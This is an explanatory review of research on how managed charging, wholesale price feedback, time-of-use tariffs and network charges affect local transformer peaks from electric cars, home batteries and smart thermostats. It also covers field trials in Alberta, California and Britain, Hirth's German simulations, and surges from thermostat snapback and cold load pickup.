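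When drivers did activate the feature, their charging sessions added much less demand between midnight and 04:00 than unmanaged sessions, and none between 16:00 and 21:00. The comparison is not randomized, and drivers might, for example, choose managed charging on days when they don't need the car early. But it suggests that the software could shift charging when drivers used it.

### Why volunteers' results do not carry over

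A programme's effect on the grid depends on how much each participant's demand changes and how many people participate. The Alberta experiment measured what happens when all ten cars on a transformer enter the programme. FortisAlberta has more than 600,000 customers, but the experiment recruited only the few drivers who responded to an advertisement, installed an app and connected their cars. It could not show how many others would have joined.

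At California's highest enrolment rate, 4.6% of drivers, central scheduling could rarely coordinate cars on a small transformer. If enrolled drivers were spread randomly, about 62% of transformers serving ten electric cars would have no managed car, and only about 7% would have two or more that could take turns charging. A single managed car could wait until the others had finished, but this would not prevent the other nine from starting together.

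Volunteers can also differ from other households in how they would charge without the programme. Before the Californian experiment began, the households that later enrolled already used more electricity between midnight and 04:00, and less in the late afternoon and evening, than those that declined. Among households offered 20 dollars a month, 85% of those that enrolled were already on a tariff for electric car owners, compared with 38% of those that did not. Households that have already moved their charging out of the evening have less left to move, but if many of them start charging when the cheap period begins, they may be the ones whose night charging needs to be staggered.

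Burlig and colleagues also estimated how much participation in managed charging the local network would need. They used data on 173 feeders, medium-voltage lines that each supply many local transformers. For each feeder, they divided the spare capacity in the busiest hour by 7 kW to find how many new chargers could run at once. Managed charging would have to control any chargers beyond that number. If 5% of homes acquired a new charger, enrolment of 4.6% would be enough on 56% of the feeders. If 25% of homes did, the same enrolment would be enough on only 9%.

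The simulation assumes that every enrolled car follows a perfect schedule, which overstates how well managed charging worked in practice. It also assumes that every new charger would otherwise run in the busiest hour, which exaggerates the need for control. A feeder with 1,330 customers, the median in the data, would gain about 330 chargers if a quarter of homes bought one. These would draw 2.3 MW if they all ran together, but less than 0.6 MW at a coincidence factor of 0.25. The actual load depends on how strongly tariffs synchronize the chargers. The low enrolment rate is therefore firmer evidence than the share of feeders it would protect.

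San Mateo County is not typical either. It has many early buyers of electric cars, who might be keener than most to try a charging app, but it is also wealthy, so 40 dollars a month may matter less there. Even so, volunteers' behaviour is a poor guide to take-up. Rapson helped run the Californian experiment and Shaffer the Albertan one, and in their joint paper they attribute the contrast largely to the difference between volunteers and the general population. They add that programme design matters too.

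Drivers in Alberta lost a day's reward if they overrode the schedule, while those in California could ignore managed charging and still collect the full payment. Burlig and colleagues conclude that monthly payments are a weak incentive when customers can bypass the software, but expect stricter conditions to reduce enrolment further.

Even with full participation, the Californian software would not have protected transformers, because it had no information about the load on local equipment. It used only the driver's departure time, electricity prices, carbon emissions and any solar power at home. Peninsula Clean Energy resells electricity over wires owned by Pacific Gas & Electric. Rapson and Shaffer point out that such a reseller has little incentive to prevent local overloads, because it does not pay for the damage.

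### Making managed charging the default

Many more households might take part in managed charging if they were enrolled automatically and could opt out. This is currently difficult for utilities to arrange, because they often do not know which customers have a home charger and need the owner's permission to control the car. Burlig and colleagues suggest requiring owners to register high-capacity home chargers with the network operator, which would then automatically enrol them in a programme designed around transformer limits. They note that automatic enrolment has greatly increased participation in other settings. Rapson and Shaffer raise the possibility of making managed charging mandatory for new home chargers if voluntary programmes attract too few people.

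The Alberta experiment offers some support for making managed charging the default. The researchers assigned drivers to the managed group without asking for separate consent, and most accepted it. But all of them had already volunteered for a charging study. Automatic enrolment across a whole region would include people who never wanted an app, and nobody has yet shown how many of them would leave.

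In a separate field experiment, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) compared households with fully automated equipment, households that had to respond through an app and households that had to adjust their appliances by hand. When asked to reduce demand at peak times, the fully automated households cut their consumption five times as much as those that had to act themselves. Households using the app did no better than those adjusting appliances by hand. This suggests that a programme should manage every charging session unless the driver intervenes, instead of asking drivers to decide each time they plug in.

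Managed charging still needs a reliable connection, even when drivers are enrolled by default. The nine Teslas in Alberta dropped out even though their drivers had been enrolled automatically in the managed group. If many cars lose their connection, they may return to whatever schedule they followed before, which could be a timer set to the start of the cheap period.

Regulators could avoid the enrolment problem by billing every household for its highest demand. Rapson and Shaffer cite Belgian research in which such a fee reduced households' maximum demand by about 1% to 3%, and peak demand on transformers serving many electric cars by 6% to 7%. The fee encourages households to charge their cars more slowly but, as the Swedish simulations showed, gives them no reason to take turns with their neighbours.

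### Tariffs that put the supplier in control

A supplier can also offer customers cheaper electricity in return for accepting managed charging as part of a tariff. The British supplier Octopus Energy does this with Intelligent Octopus Go. *Price Sensitivity and the Welfare Impacts of Managed Charging* (Simpson, Metcalfe and Schein, 2024) reports that the supplier decides when the car charges, and the customer pays 7.5p per kilowatt-hour for the whole home's electricity between 23:30 and 05:30 and about 30p at other times.

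Their plan for a randomized trial covered 13,233 Octopus customers. A control group received no email, and the others received one inviting them to switch to the tariff with a payment of £0, £5 or £50 a month. One of the groups offered £50 would lose the payment if they overrode the supplier's control, so the researchers could test how much customers valued being able to override it.

*AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tariff cut household demand in peak hours by 42%, and that all of that reduction moved to cheaper periods. Customers rarely overrode the software, and more than half of the households never did, according to *AI-managed EV charging ‘could save £650’ on bills* (Evison, 2025). Of the households that switched to the tariff, 85% kept it for the full 12 months, Evison also reports. None of the participants had been on a smart tariff before, so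 they were probably closer to later adopters than the volunteers in most charging trials were.

These results concern people who accepted the tariff. Burlig and colleagues say enrolment in the British trial was about as low as in their own, so combining managed charging with a cheaper price did not make a single email much more effective. The British trial also showed evidence of selection, because a non-randomized comparison covering a different sample of households gave a noticeably different estimate of the tariff's effect. Some of the researchers came from the Centre for Net Zero, which belongs to Octopus's parent group.

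But over several years, a tariff can attract far more people than one round of emails. Octopus Energy's *Intelligent Octopus Go* cites the regulator's count of 502,000 British households on smart tariffs for electric cars in January 2024. More than half were Octopus customers, and most of those customers used Intelligent Octopus Go, which implies at least 125,000 households. Drivers may choose the tariff for its price, without much interest in managed charging.

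Whether this relieves local transformers is less certain. The British trial mainly showed a lower evening peak, but the Albertan time-of-use group also lowered its evening peak while increasing overloads at night. A supplier can start charging cars at different times, but its cheap rate for the rest of the home still begins at 23:30 for everyone. The supplier also needs to know which cars share a transformer and how much capacity is left. UK Power Networks' *UK-first trial shows shifting EV charging can help manage renewable energy* describes an attempt to provide a local signal, in which more than 1,500 cars controlled by Octopus or ev.energy responded to changing network prices.

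Without a local signal, the supplier's software follows wholesale prices. Bailey and colleagues expect hourly market prices to make local peaks worse than time-of-use tariffs do, because cars would have fewer cheap hours in which to charge. They did not test real-time pricing or account for price feedback, which might push some cars out of the cheapest hour.

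## German simulations in which market prices spread charging out

Most researchers who simulate price-responsive electric cars leave out price feedback, as Bailey and colleagues did. Hirth, an energy economist in Berlin, reviewed 38 simulations of how such cars affect local grids. In 34 of them, wholesale prices are fixed in advance and don't change however many cars charge in the cheapest hour.

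Assuming a fixed wholesale price is reasonable for one car, but the simulations cover many. If half the homes in Germany's one- and two-family houses had a price-responsive car, there would be 9.5 million such cars. Their chargers could together draw 105 GW, far too much for the price to stay the same.

Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, found the same gap in research on home batteries, where none of 18 simulations let prices respond.

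### One street, multiplied by 190,000

To measure the difference, Hirth simulated 100 single-family homes on one local transformer, hour by hour, using German weather, demand and prices from 2025. Half of the homes have solar panels, 20 have a heat pump, and 20 have a car that charges regardless of price. He then added as many as 50 price-responsive cars, each with a 60 kWh battery and an 11 kW charger. These cars stay plugged in whenever they are at home and must be at least 80% charged when they leave. Software charges and discharges each car to minimize the household's annual bill, and can sell electricity back to the grid. The household pays the hourly wholesale price plus 10 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for network charges and taxes.

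In the fixed-price version, the software works with the actual prices of 2025. In the feedback version, the price in each hour depends on demand:

wholesale price = a × R³ + ε

R is the residual load in gigawatts, which is national demand, including the cars, minus wind and solar output. Hirth estimated the constant a from 2025 prices; it is 0.0018 if the price is in euros per megawatt-hour. ε is the part of each hour's price that residual load does not explain, and he kept it unchanged. Because R is cubed, prices climb faster as residual load grows. Leaving ε aside, 10 GW of extra charging raises the price from 14 to 49 euros if the residual load was 20 GW, and from 49 to 115 euros if it was 30 GW.

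Hirth scaled the street up 190,000 times to represent the whole country, and added large-scale storage to stand in for pumped hydro, cross-border trade and flexible power plants. He then calculated an equilibrium, a set of prices and charging schedules in which the prices result from the charging and no household can save money by changing its schedule.

His main measure is the street's average draw from the grid in the busiest 1% of hours, because transformers tolerate short overloads. Without the price-responsive cars, this peak is 143 kW and falls on winter evenings. Adding 50 of these cars raises it by 260% at fixed prices, but only by 5% with price feedback. A new peak appears once 5% to 10% of homes have such a car at fixed prices, compared with about 35% with feedback.

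Both percentages are adjusted for the 18% more electricity that the street uses, so a peak that grows by 18% counts as unchanged. But a transformer has to carry the whole load. Without the adjustment, the peak is about 607 kW at fixed prices and 177 kW with feedback. Even the lower peak is an increase of about a quarter.

The 260% figure also depends heavily on cars selling electricity. A car that discharges in the evening has to buy the energy back later, often at night. When Hirth allowed the cars only to charge, as most cars do today, the adjusted peak rose by 119% at fixed prices and fell by 6% with feedback.

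Feedback lowers the peak because each car charges at lower power over more hours, and because smaller price differences make it less profitable to buy electricity for resale. The schedules then depend more on trips and solar output, which differ between households. In the battery simulations, feedback reduced the average correlation between two batteries' hourly schedules from 0.88 to 0.54. The whole fleet ran at full power in the same direction for 169 hours of the year at fixed prices, but for seven hours with feedback. Hirth found that if half the homes had a battery, the street's peak would rise by 83% at fixed prices and fall by 6% with feedback.

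### Two formulas for the new peak

In *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, Hirth (2026) explains the difference with two short formulas for home batteries, which are simpler to model than cars because they never leave the house.

At fixed prices, every battery charges at full power in the cheapest hours, so

new peak = B_c + X × P

B_c is the background load in the cheapest hour, which is what the street draws without its batteries, minus its own solar output. X is the number of batteries and P is the rated power of each. In the base case, B_c is 78 kW and there are 50 batteries of 4 kW, so the new peak is 78 + 50 × 4 = 278 kW, compared with an old peak of 169 kW.

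With feedback, the peak depends on how residual load changes overnight. Residual load falls to a low point in the small hours and then rises again. The batteries fill this trough from the bottom, where the price is lowest. In equilibrium, the price is the same in every hour in which they charge below full power, since otherwise some of them would move to a cheaper hour. Because the price in this model depends only on residual load, residual load including the charging is also the same in those hours.

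Suppose the trough is V-shaped and its sides rise by r gigawatts per hour. If the batteries fill it to a depth of D gigawatts, the filled part extends D ÷ r hours to each side of the low point. It is a triangle with height D and width 2D ÷ r, so its area is D² ÷ r gigawatt-hours. This area equals E, the energy that all the country's batteries take in that night, so D = √(rE).

D is also the highest power at which the national fleet charges. A street whose batteries hold a share s of the national total draws the same share of that power, which gives

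new peak = B_v + s√(rE)

B_v is the street's background load in the hour when national residual load is lowest.

The base case uses the night of 9 to 10 December 2025, when the slope r was 3.9 GW per hour. The national fleet takes in 76 GWh, so D is √(3.9 × 76), or about 17 GW. Each of the 190,000 identical streets has a share s of 1 ÷ 190,000 of D, or about 91 kW. With a background load of 68 kW, the new peak is 159 kW, just below the old peak of 169 kW. The full simulation gave 163 kW for the same night. The two results are close partly because Hirth took the night from the simulation, as the formula cannot predict which night will be the worst.

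The second formula does not contain the batteries' rated power. A stronger charger makes no difference because the fleet spreads its charging over the equivalent of about four and a half hours at its highest power, while a single battery needs only 2.2 hours at full power to fill up. The formula also does not contain the steepness of the price curve, which changes the price at the surface of the trough but not the surface's height. The car simulations show a similar pattern. Doubling the charging power to 22 kW raised the increase from 260% to 549% under fixed prices, but only from 5% to 8% with feedback.

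### Where the feedback is too weak

The wholesale price responds to the national fleet, not to the cars on one street. If only half as many streets had batteries, the national battery energy would halve and each of those streets would hold twice the share of it. Local charging would rise by a factor of √2, from 91 to 128 kW, and the peak would reach 196 kW, above the old one. A single street with twice as many batteries as the others would barely affect the national price, so its charging would double to about 181 kW and its peak would reach about 249 kW.

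The table shows how much the street's peak changes in Hirth's car simulations under different assumptions, after his adjustment for higher consumption.

| Assumption | Fixed prices | With price feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Base case, 50 price-responsive cars | +260% | +5% |
| Half as many streets with such cars | +260% | +42% |
| A quarter as many streets | +260% | +78% |
| 50 terawatt-hours more wind power a year | +260% | +23% |
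| Power system of 2035 | +264% | +43% |
| Measured household demand from Zurich | +344% | +41% |
| Single highest hour of the year | +215% | +18% |
| Quarter-hourly calculation | +248% | +3% |

Local clusters of electric cars weaken the result the most. With a quarter as many streets, the transformer carries about 2.1 times its old peak once the added consumption is included. This may be normal early in the adoption of electric cars, because a few streets already have many of them while the national fleet is still too small to move prices much.

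Wind and solar power weaken the feedback because they lower residual load to a range where the price curve is nearly flat. At a residual load of 5 GW, another 10 GW of charging raises the price only from 0.2 to about 6 euros, too little to shift many cars to other hours. The 2035 scenario, with 200 GW of wind and 250 GW of solar capacity, is therefore more relevant than the base case for planning transformers that will last for decades.

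When ε is strongly negative, a single hour can be so cheap that no amount of charging makes it as expensive as the hours around it. All batteries then charge at full power, as they would at fixed prices. In the battery simulations, such hours occur around midday on sunny days, when the street's own solar panels supply much of the electricity. But if a local cloud covered the street while the rest of the country was sunny, the panels would supply less. The street's 50 batteries could then draw 200 kW, while Hirth estimates that demand could rise by only about 110 kW before exceeding the old peak. His weather data average out local clouds, so they cannot show how often this would happen.

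Hourly averages also miss peaks shorter than an hour. The simulated cars need about 5 kWh of home charging on an average day, which takes less than half an hour at 11 kW. If 50 cars each take 5.5 kWh during the same hour, the hourly calculation gives a load of 275 kW. Real chargers that all start on the hour at full power would draw 550 kW for the first 30 minutes, then nothing. The quarter-hourly calculation narrows this gap, but it still allows a charger to run at partial power throughout each interval.

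Price feedback limits how much load ends up in an hour, but not how abruptly that load starts, and even a quarter of an hour is far too long a timescale for grid frequency. On the December night in the worked example, the national fleet's charging increases by up to 3.9 GW from one hour to the next. If the batteries all adjusted their power on the hour, that increase would happen all at once. It would be nearly three times the 1,400 MW loss that NESO currently has to secure the British system against, although Germany shares its frequency with much of continental Europe and so has far more inertia to slow frequency changes.

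### Other models that include price feedback

Hirth's papers use the same model, so their results do not independently confirm one another. He also manages a consultancy for the electricity industry, though he reports that no client funded or commissioned the work. The four earlier simulations with price feedback are a more independent check. All four found lower peaks than fixed-price studies with similar numbers of cars, but three still found new peaks.

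*Flexibility in electricity wholesale markets and distribution grids* (Lilienkamp, Namockel and Ruhnau, 2025) is the most detailed of these simulations. It combines a model of the European electricity market with 16,191 representative German low-voltage grids, and assumes 15 million electric cars in 2030 and 35 million in 2045. The cars charge only at home and cannot sell electricity. If they charge as soon as they arrive home, their combined load peaks at about 12 GW around 18:00. If they follow wholesale prices, it reaches as much as 40 GW in single hours, even though prices respond to their demand.

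Many transformers could not carry that load. In 2030, up to 7.8 GW of charging by price-following cars would have to move to other hours to stay within transformer limits and use local solar power, compared with under 0.6 GW for cars that charge on arrival. By 2045, price-following cars would require shifts of up to 28.8 GW. These are upper estimates in one respect, because every simulated driver takes part and plugs in whenever the car is at home.

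The 40 GW does not contradict Hirth's result. It amounts to only 2.7 kW per car, while the fleet's highest charging load in Hirth's feedback simulation is about half its rated power, or 5.5 kW per car. His cars therefore bunch together at least as strongly in their busiest hour. The two studies differ mainly in how they judge the consequences. Hirth compares a typical street's load with its previous peak, averaged over 88 hours. Lilienkamp and colleagues check each hour against transformers of different sizes, which they based on data from 198 German network operators. A load that rises by a quarter may overload a small transformer but not a large one.

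They also agree with him that fixed prices exaggerate the problem. When they repeated the calculation with fixed prices, the highest national charging load was 75% higher. Resolving the overloads need not be expensive, because charging can often move to a neighbouring hour when electricity is almost as cheap. Lilienkamp and colleagues estimate that shifting charging and curtailing some solar power would cost roughly a tenth as much as enlarging every overloaded transformer, if the coordination works perfectly.

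In the older models, the outcome depends mainly on how much renewable energy is in the system. As Hirth reports, Verzijlbergh and colleagues simulated a Dutch cable serving about 1,000 homes and 500 electric cars. With 15 GW of wind power in the national system, charging at the lowest cost raised the cable's peak by 47%, compared with 35% for uncontrolled charging. With 2 GW of wind, lowest-cost charging created no new peak. Salah and colleagues found a similar pattern at 49 Swiss substations, where market prices reduced overloads when renewable energy's share was low and increased them when it was medium or high.

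Flath and Gottwalt obtained the most favourable result, a peak well below the one under a flat tariff. But their price rose with the demand of the same 900 homes whose peak they measured. A national wholesale price does not follow the demand of one local group of homes.

### Whether retailers foresee the response

Under a typical German real-time tariff, customers receive the next day's prices in advance, and those prices do not change when the cars start charging. Charging demand can therefore affect these prices only if the retailer predicts how much electricity its customers' cars will draw at each price and includes that demand in its day-ahead auction bids. Prices for popular charging hours are then already higher when customers see them.

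Retailers have a reason to predict the response correctly, because one that buys too little electricity for the cheap hours has to make up the difference later, often at a worse price. Hirth adds that trading firms could notice the pattern and profit from it, which would also push up the day-ahead price. His simulations assume that the market predicts the response correctly, but in the car paper he mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not. Lilienkamp and colleagues likewise expect that customers with day-ahead tariffs may behave as in the fixed-price calculation, leaving suppliers to pay for the imbalance.

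Even accurate predictions would not always spread charging out. In equilibrium, several hours of the night have the same price, so a battery's owner has no reason to prefer one over another. The retailer has bought electricity for an even spread, but the prices alone don't produce one. If every home's software picks the earliest of the equally cheap hours, the whole fleet starts together. Lilienkamp and colleagues illustrate this problem with their fixed-price calculation, in which they gave the cars the same prices that had emerged from the feedback calculation and the peak was still 75% higher.

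A small price difference can set off a cycle. If one hour is slightly cheaper, all the batteries charge in that hour, and the retailers' purchases no longer match demand. If the retailers expect the same response the next day, they bid more for that hour and make it the most expensive, so the batteries charge in another hour instead. Hirth acknowledges that charging can jump back and forth without settling. This cycling is less likely when batteries differ, or when their wear costs rise with use, because each battery then has a single best schedule that the retailer can predict.

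He calculated the equilibrium directly and assumed that households would follow it. That is a fair assumption when a contract lets the supplier control the cars, since the supplier can carry out the schedule it bought electricity for. It is a much stronger assumption for millions of homes whose software schedules charging independently from a list of prices, so for them 5% is closer to a best case than to a forecast.

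### Reacting to the last price or the last peak

Prices and demand may not settle at an equilibrium even if one exists. In *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2012) showed that passing wholesale prices on to consumers in real time creates a feedback loop that can be very volatile or even unstable, depending on how strongly consumers respond to prices compared with producers.

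In a simplified example, consumers react to the last price, and their response is half as strong as the producers'. A 10% rise in price then reduces demand enough to lower the next price by 5%, which increases demand and raises the following price by 2.5%, and the swings die out. If the consumers' response is one and a half times as strong as the producers', the swings grow from 10% to 15% and then to 22.5%. Roozbehani and colleagues expected storage and automated demand to make consumers more responsive, and therefore prices more volatile. Responsive demand spreads charging out in Hirth's equilibrium, but it can also prevent the market from reaching that equilibrium.

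How users learn from earlier outcomes also matters. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a charge that large electricity users in Texas pay based on their demand during the system's peak hour in each month from June to September. The charge works out to about 67,000 dollars per megawatt-hour, more than ten times the price of the energy, so users try hard to avoid those hours, but their own decisions help determine when the peaks occur.

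In the simplest case, two users can each use power in one of two periods with equal background demand. If both start in the first period, it becomes the peak, and each has a reason to move to the second. If both move, the second becomes the peak, and each has the same reason to move back. Both would be better off if only one moved.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated flexible users with a combined demand of 5,000 MW on the Texas system's peak day in 2023. The users revised their plans every 15 minutes. Under one rule, each user assumed that the others would repeat their latest choices. Under the other, each planned for the average of everything the others had done so far. Across all cases, the first rule reduced the system's peak by an average of 2.15%, and the second reduced it by an average of 5.53%. In the worst case, the first rule raised the peak by 1.08%, when users could draw only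 20% more than their usual demand and so had little room to make up for the hours they avoided. Averaging helps because one unusual outcome changes each user's expectations only slightly, so users don't all shift their demand to other hours at once.

With total flexible demand held constant, the number of users made little difference to how far the peak fell, since they all followed the same rule. The peak fell furthest when some users followed one forecast and the rest followed another. The first forecast ranked the likely peak hours without considering how users would respond. When every user followed it, they left those hours together and created secondary peaks in nearby hours. The second forecast anticipated this response and pointed to different hours.

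The simulated users were industrial and were avoiding an expensive hour, while homes looking for a cheap hour have much less money at stake. But the same logic applies to any software that plans tonight's charging from last night's result. If last night's cheapest hour was crowded, the homes that learn this and avoid it will crowd another hour.

### Tariffs and network charges set in advance

Hirth's first formula applies to time-of-use tariffs because they have no price feedback. He tested this with a time-of-use tariff derived from equilibrium prices, which produced the same peak as fixed wholesale prices. The night peaks measured in Britain are consistent with his argument, because most of the cars measured there charged during fixed cheap hours.

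Hirth extends the argument to network charges that vary by time of day, which German network operators recently introduced to relieve their grids. He claims that these charges worsen local peaks from price-responsive batteries. Operators set the charges in advance, so the charges are another signal that is the same for every home and does not respond to the load.

Suppose a network charge meant to protect street transformers falls by 5 cents per kilowatt-hour (50 euros per megawatt-hour) at midnight, and residual load is 30 GW both before and after. Charging after midnight then stays cheaper than before midnight until the wholesale price has risen by the same amount, from 49 to 99 euros per megawatt-hour. On Hirth's price curve, that takes about 8 GW of additional charging. Divided among 190,000 streets, the charging attracted by the lower network charge is 42 kW per street.

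Some evidence supports him. Hirth cites a simulation of a German network by Lersch and colleagues, in which hourly market prices raised the highest transformer loading from 29% to 70% of its rating. A time-varying network charge raised it further, to 91%. Van Montfoort and colleagues tested a network charge on consumption above 5 kW in a randomized trial with 600 Dutch households that had car chargers. In one version, the charge applied only between 17:00 and 02:00, and drivers moved their charging to after 02:00. In groups of ten homes, the new overloads outweighed the relief during the hours when the network charge applied.

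A network charge can also depend on the load on the transformer instead of the time of day, as it did in the Dutch experiment at public charging stations. The cheapest rates came with a limit to prevent a delayed peak. The transformers were congested 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% under uncontrolled charging. That is a modest improvement, but neither a fixed night rate nor a national wholesale price can respond to the load on a particular transformer.

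## Thermostats that heat, cool and restart together

Heating and cooling also become price-responsive load when a home energy agent controls the thermostat. The building stores the energy, but it gains or loses heat within hours, whereas a car battery keeps its charge for weeks. The agent usually changes the temperature setting, and the thermostat then switches the equipment on or off.

A thermostat keeps the temperature within a band around its setting. If the setting is 22°C and the band is one degree wide, an air conditioner starts at 22.5°C and stops at 21.5°C. Suppose on a hot afternoon the home warms by 2°C an hour with the air conditioner off and cools by 2°C an hour with it on. The unit then runs for 30 minutes, stays off for 30 minutes and starts again.

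In 1,000 such homes with 3 kW units, about half the units run at any moment, drawing 1.5 MW in total. If they cycle independently, the number running stays between roughly 470 and 530 about 95% of the time. The coincidence factor is therefore about 0.5, so perfect synchronization could at most double the load. The car chargers in the earlier example had a factor of 0.25, so it could quadruple their load. On an extremely hot day, when every air conditioner runs without a break, synchronization cannot raise the load any further.

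Suppose a utility raises all 1,000 settings by 2°C at 16:00. Every home is cooler than the new lower limit of 23.5°C, so every unit stops. The warmest homes reach the new upper limit at 17:00 and the coolest at 17:30. Each unit then runs for half an hour, so all 1,000 are running at 17:30 and none at 18:00. If the homes were identical, their total demand would keep swinging between zero and 3 MW. Real homes gradually fall out of step because their cycles differ. If a unit with a 54-minute cycle and one with a 60-minute cycle start together, then four and a half hours later one switches on as the other switches off.

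When the utility restores the old setting at 19:00, every home is too warm and every unit starts. The units all run for at least an hour, and some for an hour and a half, together drawing up to 3 MW. Utilities call this recovery surge snapback. A power cut has the same effect, and so does a price change if software turns the cooling down during expensive hours.

### Air-conditioning events in California

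The Sacramento Municipal Utility District runs a programme that adjusts customers' smart thermostats on hot afternoons. Smart thermostats connect to the internet and can follow a schedule or a remote command. These events last up to four hours, and customers can override them. In *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty evaluated the programme over the summers of 2022 to 2025. About 28,900 customers had enrolled by 2025.

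Before an event, the thermostats cool the homes more than usual, which raises demand. When the event starts, they switch to a higher temperature setting and most air conditioners stop, which reduces demand. The reduction shrinks as homes warm up to the new setting and some residents override it. In four-hour events in 2024, the reduction averaged 1.32 kW per home in the best hour and 0.34 kW in the worst. After the event, the air conditioners cool the homes back down, which pushes demand above its normal level.

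Across all event hours in 2025, customers on the standard plan used an average of 2.26 kW each instead of the expected 3.04 kW. If all 28,306 of them took part, the total reduction would be about 22 MW. A smaller group also paid an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events. They reduced their demand by more, 0.99 kW on average, but in 2023 and 2024 their recovery surge was much higher than other customers'. In 2025 it was similar or lower, and Liddell and colleagues found no simple explanation for the change.

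*Beyond Automation*, by Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, describes a smaller Californian test that controlled thermostats in 63 homes between 2023 and 2025. Its results allow a rough estimate of how much of the energy saved during an event is used at other times. On summer days in 2025 without pre-cooling, homes that completed the event used 0.60 kW less between 16:00 and 19:00, or 1.8 kWh in total. Their energy cost for the whole day was 97.8% of the expected value, and the average price they paid per kilowatt-hour was 98.0% of the expected value. Their total consumption was therefore about 99.8% of the expected value, so they must have used nearly all of the 1.8 kWh in other hours. If they used it within two hours after the event, the surge averaged about 0.9 kW per home, which is larger than the reduction.

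That figure is probably too high. A warmer home takes in less heat from outside, so some of the saving should be permanent. Bourg and colleagues calculated expected consumption from ten earlier days, and a 2% error in that baseline would change the result by about 0.5 kWh. Even so, a utility that ends an event at 19:00 on a hot day should expect a large part of the avoided demand to return soon afterwards, when solar output is falling.

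### Default morning schedules and electric heating

Thermostats that share a schedule can also synchronize without a utility or a price coordinating them. Many households let the temperature fall at night to save energy, and their thermostats raise it again before they wake up. The IoT M2M Council's *Smart thermostats strain electricity grids* quotes Max Zhang of Cornell University, who gives the example of a 06:00 default that nobody changes.

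Zhang and Zachary Lee studied the effect in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), published in *Applied Energy*. They used data that 2,200 New York customers of the thermostat maker ecobee had agreed to share. *Smart thermostats could complicate transition from fossil fuels, study finds* (Rives, 2022) reports that average energy use in these homes rose by 40% around 06:05. In a passage quoted by Utility Dive, the paper instead puts the daily average morning peak in heating demand 40% above earlier estimates, which had left out the recovery from automatic night-time settings.

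The 40% is the gap between two ways of estimating heating demand, and it does not measure what happens when a neighbourhood installs smart thermostats. It applies only to heating, so if heating made up half of the morning peak in the earlier estimates, the correction would raise the whole peak by 20%. Zhang says the problem does not exist yet because few homes have heat pumps. People who share their thermostat data may use automatic schedules more than others do.

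Zhang distinguishes the moment many heat pumps start from the high demand that follows. Cornell's graduate housing solves the starting problem by giving each heat pump a random delay. As with cars that need hours of charging, a short delay does little to reduce the demand that follows, because heat pumps that each need two hours to warm a home still run together for most of that time. Zhang's main remedy is better insulation, so that homes cool less overnight and need less heat in the morning. Lee and Zhang also suggest paying customers to spread their heating over more hours.

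### A local market that puts air conditioners in step

A local market may not prevent all this, even though its price can respond to the load on a particular cable. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2017) simulated such a market for 1,000 air conditioners with a combined power of 5,600 kW. Their supply cable could carry 70% of that, or 3,920 kW.

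The market works in five-minute rounds:

1. Each thermostat offers a price for the next five minutes of electricity. The offer rises with the temperature of the home relative to its setting, between 10 and 50 dollars per megawatt-hour.
2. A coordinator adds up the demand of all the units whose offers are at least as high as a base price, which comes from outside the local market.
3. If that demand exceeds the cable's limit, the coordinator raises the price until it fits.
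4. Units whose offers reach the final price may run, and the rest stay off.

The homes began at different temperatures, and the base price was 42 dollars. Few homes were warm enough for their air conditioners to offer that much, so most units stayed off and the homes warmed up. A home stops warming once its air conditioner's offer reaches the price, so a long period at a high price brings all homes to a similar distance above their thermostat settings. The temperatures had converged after about 200 minutes.

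After six hours, the base price fell to 20 dollars. Almost every unit would have run at that price, so the coordinator had to raise it to keep demand at the limit. Demand stayed flat while the homes cooled to near their settings. When the base price fell again, to 9 dollars, it was below the lowest normal offer, so it held back almost none of the units. The air conditioners were still at nearly the same point in their cycles, and groups of them started and stopped together. Demand swung widely and repeatedly hit the limit, although the base price was no longer changing.

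In these swings, the homes' temperatures carry the effect of the earlier high price forward for hours. The unstable prices that Roozbehani and colleagues described come instead from consumers overreacting to the last price.

Nazir and Hiskens identified several conditions that encourage the swings: long periods of high or flat prices, sharp price changes, similar offers and a cable limit low enough for demand to reach it repeatedly. Giving homes different temperature settings did not prevent the swings, because each home's offer depends on how far its temperature is from its own setting. The swings could also occur without all homes being in step. When the base price alternated between 14 and 24 dollars, the homes formed groups that took turns cooling. One group cooled until its offers were too low, then another that had warmed enough replaced it, and demand jumped at each change. The pattern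 lasted as long as the price kept alternating.

The market kept average demand within the limit in each five-minute round, which was its main purpose. A transformer would tolerate the swings better than a long overload. But the swings would also make voltage rise and fall, and they could coincide across many local markets if those markets received the same base price.

The evidence comes from a simulation that used abrupt price steps and left out the layout of the wires. Nazir and Hiskens note that field projects with local markets had reduced peak demand. Their result shows that a limit on total demand does not by itself prevent thermostats from synchronizing, but it does not indicate how often swings would occur in a real market.

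### When power returns after an outage

A power cut switches off every heat pump in an area, and the homes cool below their thermostat settings together. When the power returns, almost all the thermostats turn the heating on at once. Network engineers call the resulting surge in demand cold load pickup.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Mitigate Post-Outage Load Surges*, analysed 30,046 outages on medium-voltage lines in Indianapolis between 2020 and 2024. They combined smart meter data from about 520,000 customers with separate meters on some heat pumps and car chargers. For each type of equipment, they calculated

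surge ratio = extra demand in the first 15 minutes after power returns ÷ normal total demand of the affected customers

A ratio of 2 for heat pumps means that they add twice the area's normal demand, which brings the total to three times normal. After the worst 5% of outages, the ratio exceeded 1.64 in areas where 25% of customers had a heat pump and 2.91 where 45% had one.

The weather affects the size of the surge more than the number of heat pumps does. Across all the outages Shi and colleagues compared, areas with more heat pumps had the larger surge only about half the time. Among long outages in similar weather, they did about 70% of the time. In a statistical model that controlled for temperature, duration and time of day, ten percentage points more heat pumps raised the ratio by 0.17.

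They estimate that with heat pumps in 30% of homes, the ratio stays below 0.1 when it is warmer than 15°C outside but exceeds 2 in very cold weather. Many American heat pumps have backup resistance heaters, which switch on when a home gets too cold and use far more electricity for the same heat. In very cold weather, the surge reaches most of its full size after a two-hour outage, because nearly all the backup heaters will start when power returns. In cool weather, the surge keeps growing as the outage lengthens, up to at least six hours.

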